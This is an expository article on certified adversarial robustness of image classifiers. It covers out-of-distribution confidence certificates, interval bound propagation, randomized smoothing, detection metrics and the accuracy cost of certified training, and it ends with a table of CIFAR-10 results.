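# Certified robustness on out-of-distribution inputs and its cost in accuracy

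## What a robustness certificate says, and about which inputs

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning that aims to prove how a model behaves when someone makes small changes to its input. Most of its results concern image classifiers, and it grew out of two of their weaknesses. First, a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly. Second, a classifier often gives a high probability to one of its classes even when the picture belongs to none of them. For example, a network trained on a few kinds of animals and vehicles may put a chimpanzee into one of those classes with near certainty. The first weakness makes the second harder to fix, because even after training has lowered the probabilities a network gives to pictures outside its classes, a few barely visible pixel changes can make them high again.

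A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a picture within a stated size can have a specified effect, such as changing the predicted class. Training a classifier for such certificates on pictures from its own task has usually reduced its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that researchers can avoid most of this loss by instead certifying that the classifier's confidence stays low on pictures unrelated to its task. To judge this claim, readers need to know what each kind of certificate proves and for which inputs, because researchers use "robust" for properties that have little in common.

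### Confidence and the perturbation ball

A classifier takes an input $x$, here an image in the form of a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one number for each of its $K$ classes. These numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, can have any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \exp f_2(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)}.$$

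The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 67%. With $K$ classes, confidence cannot fall below $1/K$, which it reaches when all classes are equally probable. For ten classes, this minimum is 10%.

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and every other input is out-of-distribution. Out-of-distribution inputs can be unrelated or shifted, and these two kinds call for opposite responses. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including dogs and trucks. For a classifier trained on it, a photograph of a chimpanzee is an unrelated input because it belongs to none of the ten classes. The classifier should respond with low confidence, which a larger system can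 use as a signal to reject the picture or refer it to a person. A blurred photograph of a dog is a shifted input. It looks unlike the training photographs, but the classifier should still label it "dog".

The distinction between related and unrelated inputs is less clear in practice than in the definition. Bitterwolf and colleagues test a classifier of handwritten digits on handwritten letters and count every letter as unrelated, but they concede that even people cannot tell some letters, such as i and l, from digits.

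The perturbation ball of an input is the set of all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of it, and $\epsilon$ is the radius. Distance is usually measured in one of two ways. The $l_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker may alter every pixel at once as long as no value moves by more than $\epsilon$. The $l_2$ distance is ordinary Euclidean length, and the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. An $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01, which Bitterwolf and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, allows each pixel value to move by about two and a half steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and moving all of them by 0.01 covers an $l_2$ distance of about 0.55, so radii in the two measures can't be compared directly. Neither ball generally contains a rotation of the picture, a change of lighting,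 or a different photograph of the same dog.

### A failed attack and a proof

An attacker who wants to change a classifier's output usually follows gradients. In projected gradient descent, the standard method, the attacker computes which small change to each pixel would most increase the error (or the confidence, if that is the target), takes a step in that direction, moves the result back into the perturbation ball if it has left it, and repeats. If hundreds of steps from several starting points find nothing, the defender knows that this attack failed, but another perturbation in the ball might still succeed.

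In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of an attack missing an adversarial image. They ran projected gradient descent on a small network and an image of a handwritten eight, for 200 steps from 10 random starting points, with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1. The network classified the worst image the attack found as an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that it classified as a two.

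The trouble is worse around unrelated inputs, where the gradient is more often exactly zero. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If every neuron in some layer receives a negative number, the layer outputs only zeros, so small changes to the image do not affect the confidence and the gradient is zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, although a point of high confidence may lie a little further off in the same ball. Classifiers rarely have such flat regions around the images they classify well, but training that lowers confidence on unrelated images tends to produce them around those images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that they had to choose starting points carefully and reuse images that had worked against other models; otherwise, fragile models would have appeared robust.

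Robustness estimates based on attacks can be far off. In their follow-up paper, *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) attacked four published models trained with the ATOM and ACET methods. Earlier work had reported these models as nearly perfectly robust on unrelated images at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. Stronger attacks at a radius of only 0.01 almost eliminated the robustness of three of the four. For the ATOM model trained on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, attacked unrelated photographs from CIFAR-10 scored at least as high as in-distribution photographs in more than 99% of pairs.

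An attack gives a lower bound on the worst case. If it reaches a confidence of 60% somewhere in the perturbation ball, the worst case there is at least 60%. A certificate gives an upper bound, a proven limit on the model's output over the whole ball that no future attack can exceed. For one chimpanzee photograph, Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that their classifier's confidence stays below 22.7% everywhere within an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01.

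*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) separates exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists in the ball, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or return no verdict. A conservative method may return no verdict even when the ball is safe. Exact methods are slow because in the worst case they have to enumerate every combination of active and inactive neurons, and at the time of that paper nobody had run one on a network with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods scale to larger networks. Nearly all the certificates discussed from here on come from conservative methods, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a successful attack.

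### Three properties that share a name

"Certified robustness on out-of-distribution data" can refer to any of three statements about the ball $B$ around an input $x$.

- Low confidence: $\mathrm{Conf}(x') \le c$ for every $x'$ in $B$, where $c$ is some small proven number. This is what one wants around an unrelated input.
- Correct label: the classifier's answer at every $x'$ in $B$ is the true class $y$. This is what one wants around a shifted input, and around an in-distribution one.
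- Constant output: the classifier's answer at every $x'$ in $B$ is the same as its answer at $x$, right or wrong.

Constancy is the weakest of these as a statement about the world, and even a useless model can have it. A classifier that returns "dog" for every image has a constant output at every radius around every input, but it is right on only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, which is split evenly among ten classes.

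A predicted label is correct throughout the ball if it is constant there and correct at the centre. Researchers combine a constancy certificate with the known true class in this way whenever they report certified accuracy on a labelled test set. The same method works for shifted inputs if labelled shifted images exist. It fails for unrelated inputs, such as an image of a chimpanzee, because they belong to none of the ten classes.

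Neither low confidence nor constant output implies the other. In the ball around the chimpanzee photograph, the predicted class may change many times while the confidence stays below 22.7%, which does no harm to a system that rejects every prediction below, say, 50%. Conversely, a classifier could label every point in the ball "dog" with 99% confidence. Its output would be constant, and the certificate would prove that the mistake persists throughout the ball. The claim that an unrelated input is "certifiably robust" can therefore mean either that the confidence stays low or that the predicted class stays the same, and a reader has to check which one the paper proves.

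The goals of low confidence and a correct label conflict on shifted inputs, at least in a system that rejects low-confidence inputs. If the detector, which scores whether an input is in-distribution, gives the blurred dog a low score, the system rejects a picture it could have classified, and proving that the score stays low would only guarantee the rejection. No method can decide from distance to the training images alone whether a strange input should get low confidence or a correct label.

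Meinke and colleagues certify robustness around unrelated images but not around in-distribution ones, for a related reason. An unrelated image is by definition far from the task in meaning, so no imperceptible change should make a detector accept it. For a slightly altered in-distribution image, the right verdict depends on the alteration. If it resembles ordinary camera noise, the image still belongs to the task. Other patterns of the same size are so unlike anything a camera produces that one could fairly count the result as out-of-distribution. Their results on unrelated images therefore don't show whether a blurred photo of a dog keeps its label.

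### Interval bound propagation on a small network

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the certification method behind both of the Tübingen papers. Instead of one number per neuron, it passes two through the network: a lower and an upper bound on what the neuron can output while the input ranges over an $l_\infty$ ball. In the first layer the bounds on each pixel are its value minus $\epsilon$ and its value plus $\epsilon$. For a layer with weights $W$, biases $b$ and an increasing activation function $\sigma$, the new bounds are

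$$\overline{z}_k = \sigma\!\left(W^{+}\overline{z}_{k-1} + W^{-}\underline{z}_{k-1} + b\right), \qquad \underline{z}_k = \sigma\!\left(W^{+}\underline{z}_{k-1} + W^{-}\overline{z}_{k-1} + b\right),$$

where $W^{+}$ keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero, and $W^{-}$ does the same for the negative ones. The rule is ordinary interval arithmetic. To make a sum as large as possible, take the upper bound of everything that enters with a plus sign and the lower bound of everything that enters with a minus sign.

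A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show both the method and its weakness. Let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad g = h_1 - 2h_2,$$

and let the input be $x = (0.6,\ 0.5)$ with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1. At the input itself both hidden neurons output 0.1, so $g = 0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$.

Over the ball, $x_1$ ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and $x_2$ from 0.4 to 0.6. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is smallest at $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$ and largest at $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$. The sum $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ has the same limits, $0.5 + 0.4 - 1 = -0.1$ and $0.7 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.3$. ReLU sets negative values to 0, so both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 0.3. For the output, IBP combines the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$ to get the upper bound $0.3 - 2 \cdot 0 = 0.3$, and the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$ to get the lower bound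 $0 - 2 \cdot 0.3 = -0.6$. This certifies that $g$ lies between $-0.6$ and $0.3$ throughout the ball.

The true range is narrower, from $-0.5$ to $0.2$. The output reaches $0.2$ at the point $(0.6,\ 0.4)$, where $h_1 = 0.2$ and $h_2 = 0$. It reaches $-0.5$ at $(0.7,\ 0.6)$, where $h_1 = 0.1$ and $h_2 = 0.3$.

The slack arises at the last step. IBP's bounds are exact up to that point, since each hidden neuron on its own ranges from 0 to 0.3. But the upper bound on $g$ requires $h_1 = 0.3$ and $h_2 = 0$ at the same time. The first value occurs only at $(0.7,\ 0.4)$, where $x_1 + x_2 - 1 = 0.1$, so $h_2$ is 0.1 and $g$ is only 0.1. The lower bound is loose for the same reason, since $h_2 = 0.3$ occurs only at $(0.7,\ 0.6)$, where $h_1$ is 0.1 instead of 0. Both neurons depend on the same two pixels, and intervals don't represent that dependence. IBP replaces the set of pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ that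 can occur with the smallest box around it, then searches the corners of the box, which may be pairs the network cannot produce.

Suppose $g$ is a detector's score and the detector accepts an input when $g$ exceeds 0.25. The detector rejects every point in the ball, so it is robust there. But the IBP bound of 0.3 is above the threshold, so the method cannot determine whether the detector is robust.

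IBP encloses the possible outputs of each layer in a box computed from the previous layer's box, and in a deep network the slack can grow until the bounds are useless. Training can keep the bounds tight. Gowal and colleagues include the IBP bound in the quantity that training minimizes, and raise the radius slowly from zero. For a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, IBP could not exclude an error within a radius of 8/255 on 68.44% of test images. A solver that uses far more computation and comes close to an exact answer lowered this figure only to 67.96%. At the smaller radius of 2/255 the gap was wider, 55.88% against 49.98%. Computing the IBP bounds takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network, so it is practical to do at every training step.

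The same intervals can be used to certify either a correct label or low confidence. To certify a correct label, one shows that the true class's logit stays above every other logit throughout the ball. To certify low confidence, one bounds how far any logit can rise above any other. If all these gaps stay small, the softmax probabilities stay nearly equal.

### Randomized smoothing

IBP needs access to every weight and, in practice, a network trained for the purpose. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and builds a new, smoothed classifier from any base classifier. To classify $x$, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, records the base classifier's answer, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent answer. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier.

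Let $p_A$ be the probability that the base classifier returns the top class $A$ under the noise, and suppose that $p_A$ is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier then returns $A$ at every point within the $l_2$ radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a top-class probability of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.13, a probability of 0.9 certifies 0.64, and a probability of 0.99 certifies 1.16. At exactly one half the radius is zero. For scale, they note that an $l_2$ radius of 1 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel, of 25 steps in a hundred pixels, or of 8 steps in a thousand.

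Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. We know only that the base classifier assigns class $A$ to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, so the certificate must hold for the arrangement of classes that makes this share drop fastest. That arrangement has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with class $A$ on the side that the cloud is leaving. The share after the move is then $\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\right)$, which exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Because the base classifier could have such a boundary, no one can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ alone. With an additional upper bound $p_B$ on the probability of every other class, the radius becomes $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$, which equals the simpler formula when $p_B = 1 - p_A$.

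Computing $p_A$ exactly for a neural network is infeasible, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on that class's probability. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it issues a certificate, which fails with probability at most 0.1%. IBP certificates have no such failure probability. The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if every copy receives the same label, certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ at the same confidence takes on the order of 100,000 samples.

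The theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier's output is constant within the radius, which is how *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) states it. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) adds the premise that the smoothed classifier is correct at $x$, and the theorem guarantees a correct label only under that premise. If the classifier labels the chimpanzee "dog", the formula would certify that label just as it would for a real dog.

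Smoothing can bound a score as well as a label. Cohen and colleagues point to a more general result by other researchers, which implies that if a score between 0 and 1 has average $s$ under the noise at $x$, its average at $l_2$ distance $d$ is at most $\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s) + d/\sigma\right)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, an unrelated input whose average score is 0.30 cannot exceed an average of about 0.45 within an $l_2$ distance of 0.1. This certifies low confidence, again only for the averaged score.

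### How researchers score classifiers and detectors

In classification, clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed in-distribution test images that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share that it provably classifies correctly throughout the perturbation ball, so an image with a certified but wrong label counts as a failure. Empirical robustness is performance against the attacks tried so far, and a better attack may lower it.

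The usual measure of detection is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random unrelated one, where the score is often the classifier's confidence. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 100%. A tie usually counts as half a win, so a classifier with the same confidence on every input has an AUC of 50%. Bitterwolf and colleagues also define a conservative version in which ties count as zero, and report that the two versions agree for all their models.

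The worst-case AUC is what remains after each unrelated input has moved to the point of its perturbation ball with the highest score. In-distribution inputs stay where they are. Computing the highest score exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so researchers bracket it. An attack finds some point in the ball, whose score can only be equal to the maximum or below it. A certificate gives a number that is equal to the maximum or above it. Higher scores for unrelated inputs mean fewer wins for in-distribution inputs, and hence

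$$\text{guaranteed AUC} \;\le\; \text{worst-case AUC} \;\le\; \text{adversarial AUC},$$

where the guaranteed AUC uses the proven upper bounds and the adversarial AUC uses the scores that the attack reached.

In a toy example, three in-distribution inputs score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two unrelated inputs, A and B, score 0.50 and 0.20 before any attack. Pairing each in-distribution input with each unrelated one gives six pairs, and the AUC is the share of these pairs in which the in-distribution input scores higher.

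| Score used for the unrelated inputs | A | B | AUC | False positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 0.50 | 0.20 | 6/6 = 100% | 0% |
| Highest that the attack found | 0.70 | 0.30 | 5/6 = 83% | 50% |
| True maximum in the ball | 0.85 | 0.40 | 4/6 = 67% | 50% |
| Proven upper bound | 0.97 | 0.65 | 2/6 = 33% | 100% |

Outside a toy example, the third row is missing, so we know only that the worst-case AUC lies between 33% and 83%. A stronger attack would lower the upper figure, and a tighter proof would raise the lower one. For a model without a certificate, the only available bound on the confidence is 100%, and the guaranteed AUC is zero by convention, however well the model withstands attacks.

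Two published evaluations of one model gave very different upper bounds on its worst-case AUC but nearly the same guaranteed lower bound. The model, GOOD-80, is a CIFAR-10 classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained for certified low confidence. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the unrelated inputs, they report an adversarial AUC of 48.2% and a guaranteed AUC of 42.3%. Meinke and colleagues later evaluated the same trained model with a different set of attacks and obtained an adversarial AUC of 63.9% and a guaranteed AUC of 42.5%. The two evaluations may have used different samples of test images, but the small shift in the guaranteed AUC suggests that most of the difference in adversarial AUC comes from the attacks. The higher adversarial AUC is a valid but loose upper bound, and on its own it would make the model look much more robust than the earlier attack showed it to be.

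Anyone who deploys a detector must also choose a threshold above which it accepts an input. The false positive rate at 95% is the share of unrelated inputs accepted when the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better, so here the proven bounds give an upper limit on the worst case and attacks give a lower limit. In the toy set the threshold must be 0.60, because rejecting even one of the three in-distribution inputs would leave only 67% accepted. At that threshold, an attack gets one of the two unrelated inputs accepted. The proven upper bounds for both are above 0.60, so the guaranteed rate is 100%. The detector therefore has no guarantee at the threshold in use, even though its guaranteed AUC is 33%.

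## The view that certified robustness must be paid for in accuracy

Training a classifier for certificates on its own task can greatly reduce its clean accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many methods. Clean accuracy was 91.27% with ordinary training and at most 54.28% with the methods that train for certificates at an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

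One explanation is that accuracy and robustness conflict in the data themselves. If so, no advance in training will remove the loss of accuracy. The rival explanation is that the loss comes from the methods, which either fail to find accurate and robust classifiers that exist or find only classifiers whose robustness is easy to prove.

### A task on which accuracy and robustness conflict

The best-known theoretical argument for an unavoidable trade-off comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed an artificial task with two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

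$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\ 1).$$

If $p = 0.95$, a classifier using only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its mean differs by only $2\eta$ between the classes while its standard deviation is 1. The average of all $d$ weak features is much more informative, because its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the mean of this average is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the correct class on more than 99% of inputs.

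Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.06 in this example. The reliable feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. But lowering every weak feature of a positive input by 0.06 moves their means from $+0.03$ to $-0.03$, which gives them exactly the distribution they have in the negative class. The classifier that averages the weak features is then right on less than 1% of inputs.

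Other classifiers face the same problem. Consider the inputs with $x_1 = +1$ whose weak features follow the negative distribution. Without an attack, they come from the negative class, in the 5% of cases where the reliable feature is wrong. Under attack, they also come from the positive class, in the 95% of cases where it is right. No classifier can tell the two groups apart. If it labels some of these inputs positive, it makes errors on clean data and gains correct answers under attack, and it gains at most $95/5 = 19$ times as much as it loses. For inputs with $x_1 = -1$ the exchange is worse. A classifier with clean error $\gamma$ therefore satisfies

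$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches it. More training data would not help, because even the classifier with the lowest possible clean error relies on the weak features.

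Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while robust training did not. When they trained ordinary classifiers on more and more of these pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, a 2018 paper, objects that the attacked points in the artificial task are not proper adversarial examples. The objection has force because the attack changes the evidence about which class an input belongs to. In the example with 10,000 weak features, for a typical attacked input from the positive class whose reliable feature is still $+1$, the task's own probabilities give odds of more than three million to one that a clean input with the same values belongs to the negative class, so a classifier that changes its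 answer is following the evidence. Robustness and accuracy conflict here because the perturbations are large enough to move inputs of one class to where the other class normally lies. Whether small changes to photographs can do the same has to be measured.

### Image classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the $l_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images. Both are above 0.062, the distance within which two balls of the usual perturbation radius, 0.031 (8/255), overlap. The classes were also far enough apart in three other datasets, although in two of them the researchers had to exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

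They then proved that separation of this kind allows perfect accuracy and robustness together. Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, define

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest image of class } i}{r},$$

and predict the class with the smallest value. For an image of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other $f_i$ is at least 2. Moving the image by a distance of less than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so $f_y$ stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The prediction is correct throughout the ball. A separation of 0.212 gives $r = 0.106$, which is more than three times the usual radius.

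The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task are not separated in this way, because its Gaussian features can take any value and inputs from the two classes can therefore be arbitrarily close together. Their bound also applies only to perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class means. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

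Yang and colleagues prove that a good classifier exists, but their proof doesn't show how to learn one. The function $f_i$ depends on the distance to every possible image of a class, including images nobody has collected. The measurements cover finite and unusually clean datasets, and Yang and colleagues warn that real tasks may be much more complicated.

Their experiments trace the difficulty to how networks learn. Adversarial training trains a network on attacked versions of the training images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way classified 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.51% of attacked test images. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 99.84% in training and 83.51% in testing, while an ordinary network reached 93.81% in testing. So the network was both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but lost much of this on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random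 neurons during training, helped somewhat. Added to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it raised accuracy on attacked test images from 48.58% to 52.32% and barely changed accuracy on unaltered ones. The attacks used only ten gradient steps, so stronger attacks might lower all the accuracies reported for attacked images.

Tsipras and colleagues had already written that even if a perfect classifier exists for a benchmark, present networks may owe some of their accuracy to brittle features, which robust training removes. The distances Yang and colleagues measured are good evidence that CIFAR-10 does not force a trade-off at the usual radii, but do not show whether 50,000 training images are enough to learn a classifier that avoids it.

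### What a proof adds to the price

Both arguments concern robustness whether or not anyone can prove it, but certification also requires proof. Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 72.41% of test images attacked at a radius of 2/255. Yet their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Researchers who want certificates therefore build the bound into training.

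Gowal and colleagues did this with interval bound propagation. For an image of class $y$, let the margin $m_i = f_y(x) - f_i(x)$ be the lead of the true class over class $i$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on these margins:

$$L(m) = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\Bigr).$$

IBP supplies a lower bound $\underline{m}_i$ on each margin that holds throughout the perturbation ball. The training loss combines the margins at the image itself with these bounds:

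$$\kappa\, L(m) + (1-\kappa)\, L(\underline{m}).$$

The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary training, and falls as the radius grows from zero to its target. By the end, the bound makes up half or all of the loss, depending on the settings.

IBP bounds are loose, so this loss penalizes networks for slack in the bound as well as for real vulnerability. The slack arises because IBP treats neurons that depend on the same pixels as if they could vary independently. It sums the absolute values of the weights at every layer, so it ignores any cancellation between positive and negative effects.

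Training can reduce this slack by shrinking the weights, avoiding combinations that cancel, or switching neurons off. All three restrict what the network can compute and so act as regularization, pushing it towards simpler functions. This effect gets stronger as the radius grows. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained for certificates had fewer active neurons than other networks.

Training with a tighter bound often gives worse results than training with a looser one. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to how the bounds respond to small changes in the weights. CROWN, a tighter method, encloses each ReLU that might be on or off between two straight lines. It chooses the lower line based on the range of the neuron's input, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the line and make the bound jump. DeepZ, another tighter method, has no such jumps, but from early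 in training its bounds are extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly, which the looser IBP bounds provide.

The retuned results of Mao and colleagues fit this account at the larger radius, 8/255, where a hybrid called CROWN-IBP certified 32.59% of CIFAR-10 test images and plain IBP certified 35.28%. At 2/255, the hybrid was slightly ahead, with 57.11% against 55.99%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, later used an automatic search to set how much weight the hybrid keeps on the tighter bound. At 8/255, good results required a final weight close to zero, which means training ends with nearly plain IBP.

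Loose bounds may have an advantage only with current optimizers. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) cites research in which networks trained with tighter bounds could represent more functions, and attempts to make these bounds easier to optimize. If these attempts succeed, part of the current loss in accuracy will turn out to come from difficulties in optimization.

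### Mixing an attack with a bound

The true worst-case loss lies between the loss at the worst point that an attack finds and the loss that IBP computes. Adversarial training minimizes the lower figure and produces networks that are hard to certify. IBP training minimizes the upper one and produces networks that are easy to certify but less accurate. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed moving continuously between the two with a single weight $\alpha$. Their simplest version, MTL-IBP, averages the losses:

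$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\, L(m_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, L(\underline{m}),$$

where $m_{\text{adv}}$ contains the margins at the attacked image. A close relative, CC-IBP, averages the margins first and then computes one loss from them.

For example, suppose an image has two wrong classes, with margins of 0.4 and 1.5 after an attack and IBP lower bounds of $-1$ and 0.5. The loss is 0.64 under the attack and 1.46 under the bounds, so the true worst-case loss is somewhere between. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is 0.72 for MTL-IBP and 0.70 for CC-IBP. With $\alpha = 0.5$, these rise to 1.05 and 1.00. As $\alpha$ grows, more of the loss comes from the negative bound, so training does more to make the network easy to certify.

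A mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that a network is robust. A stronger verifier supplies the proof after training, using branch and bound. When a ReLU might be on or off, the verifier treats the two cases separately and bounds each one more tightly. De Palma and colleagues advise choosing $\alpha$ to suit the verifier, because a less precise verifier needs a network trained to be easier to verify. They also found that a mixed loss closer to the true worst case did not necessarily produce a better network.

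In results from Mao and colleagues at 2/255, adversarial training ($\alpha = 0$) reached a clean accuracy of 88.67% but a certified accuracy of almost zero. IBP ($\alpha = 1$) reached a clean accuracy of 67.49% and a certified accuracy of 55.99%. MTL-IBP, with a weight tuned between these two extremes, did better than IBP on both measures, with a clean accuracy of 78.82% and a certified accuracy of 64.41%.

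Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 therefore need not reduce clean or certified accuracy at first. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used a similar loss on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and lowered $\alpha$ in eight steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 at a radius of 1/255. Clean accuracy rose as $\alpha$ fell, while certified accuracy rose up to a point and then dropped steeply. The two trade off only below that point, where the IBP term already has a very small weight.

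Recent methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist extends CC-IBP with a penalty that keeps the new network's internal features close to the teacher's. At 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% over six runs. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point, and any change in certified accuracy was within the margin of error. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT instead trains the new network to give attacked images the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones.

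### Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Another family of methods limits a network's sensitivity by design. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks made from layers with such limits. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit for the whole network.

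If every logit is $L$-Lipschitz, a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ can lower the true class's logit by at most $L\epsilon$ and raise any other logit by at most $L\epsilon$. If the true class leads by a margin $m$, the prediction therefore stays correct under every perturbation smaller than $m/(2L)$. With $L = 1$, a margin of 0.1 certifies a radius of 0.05. Computing the certificate takes a single pass through the network.

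These networks also have a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, controlled by the scale of the logits in the training loss. If the loss multiplies the logits by a large number, even a narrow lead gives a low loss, so training can focus on classifying as many images correctly as possible. If the number is small, the loss stays high until the leads are wide, which favours larger certified radii over accuracy on difficult images. *LiST* (2026) states that dividing the logits by a constant has the same effect as dividing the network's Lipschitz limit by it. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses this scale to balance accuracy and robustness in networks that label every pixel of a street scene.

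Network size may explain part of the accuracy loss in this family. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. On smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10, they report the best clean and certified accuracy of any Lipschitz network. The networks' layers preserve Euclidean length, so the results concern $l_2$ balls and cannot be compared with the $l_\infty$ results in the table below.

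### Clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

All figures are percentages of the CIFAR-10 test set, and all radii are measured in $l_\infty$ distance. SortNet is a Lipschitz network designed for this distance, and the other networks use ReLU. SABR applies IBP to a small box around the attacked image instead of the whole ball.

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Figures from |
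|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.67 | about 0 | 78.71 | about 0 | Mao and colleagues |
| IBP, improved version as published in 2021 | 66.84 | 52.85 | 48.94 | 34.97 | Mao and colleagues |
| The same, retuned | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 | Mao and colleagues |
| SABR, retuned | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 | Mao and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 | Mao and colleagues |
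| CC-Dist (2026), mean of six runs | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 | De Palma |
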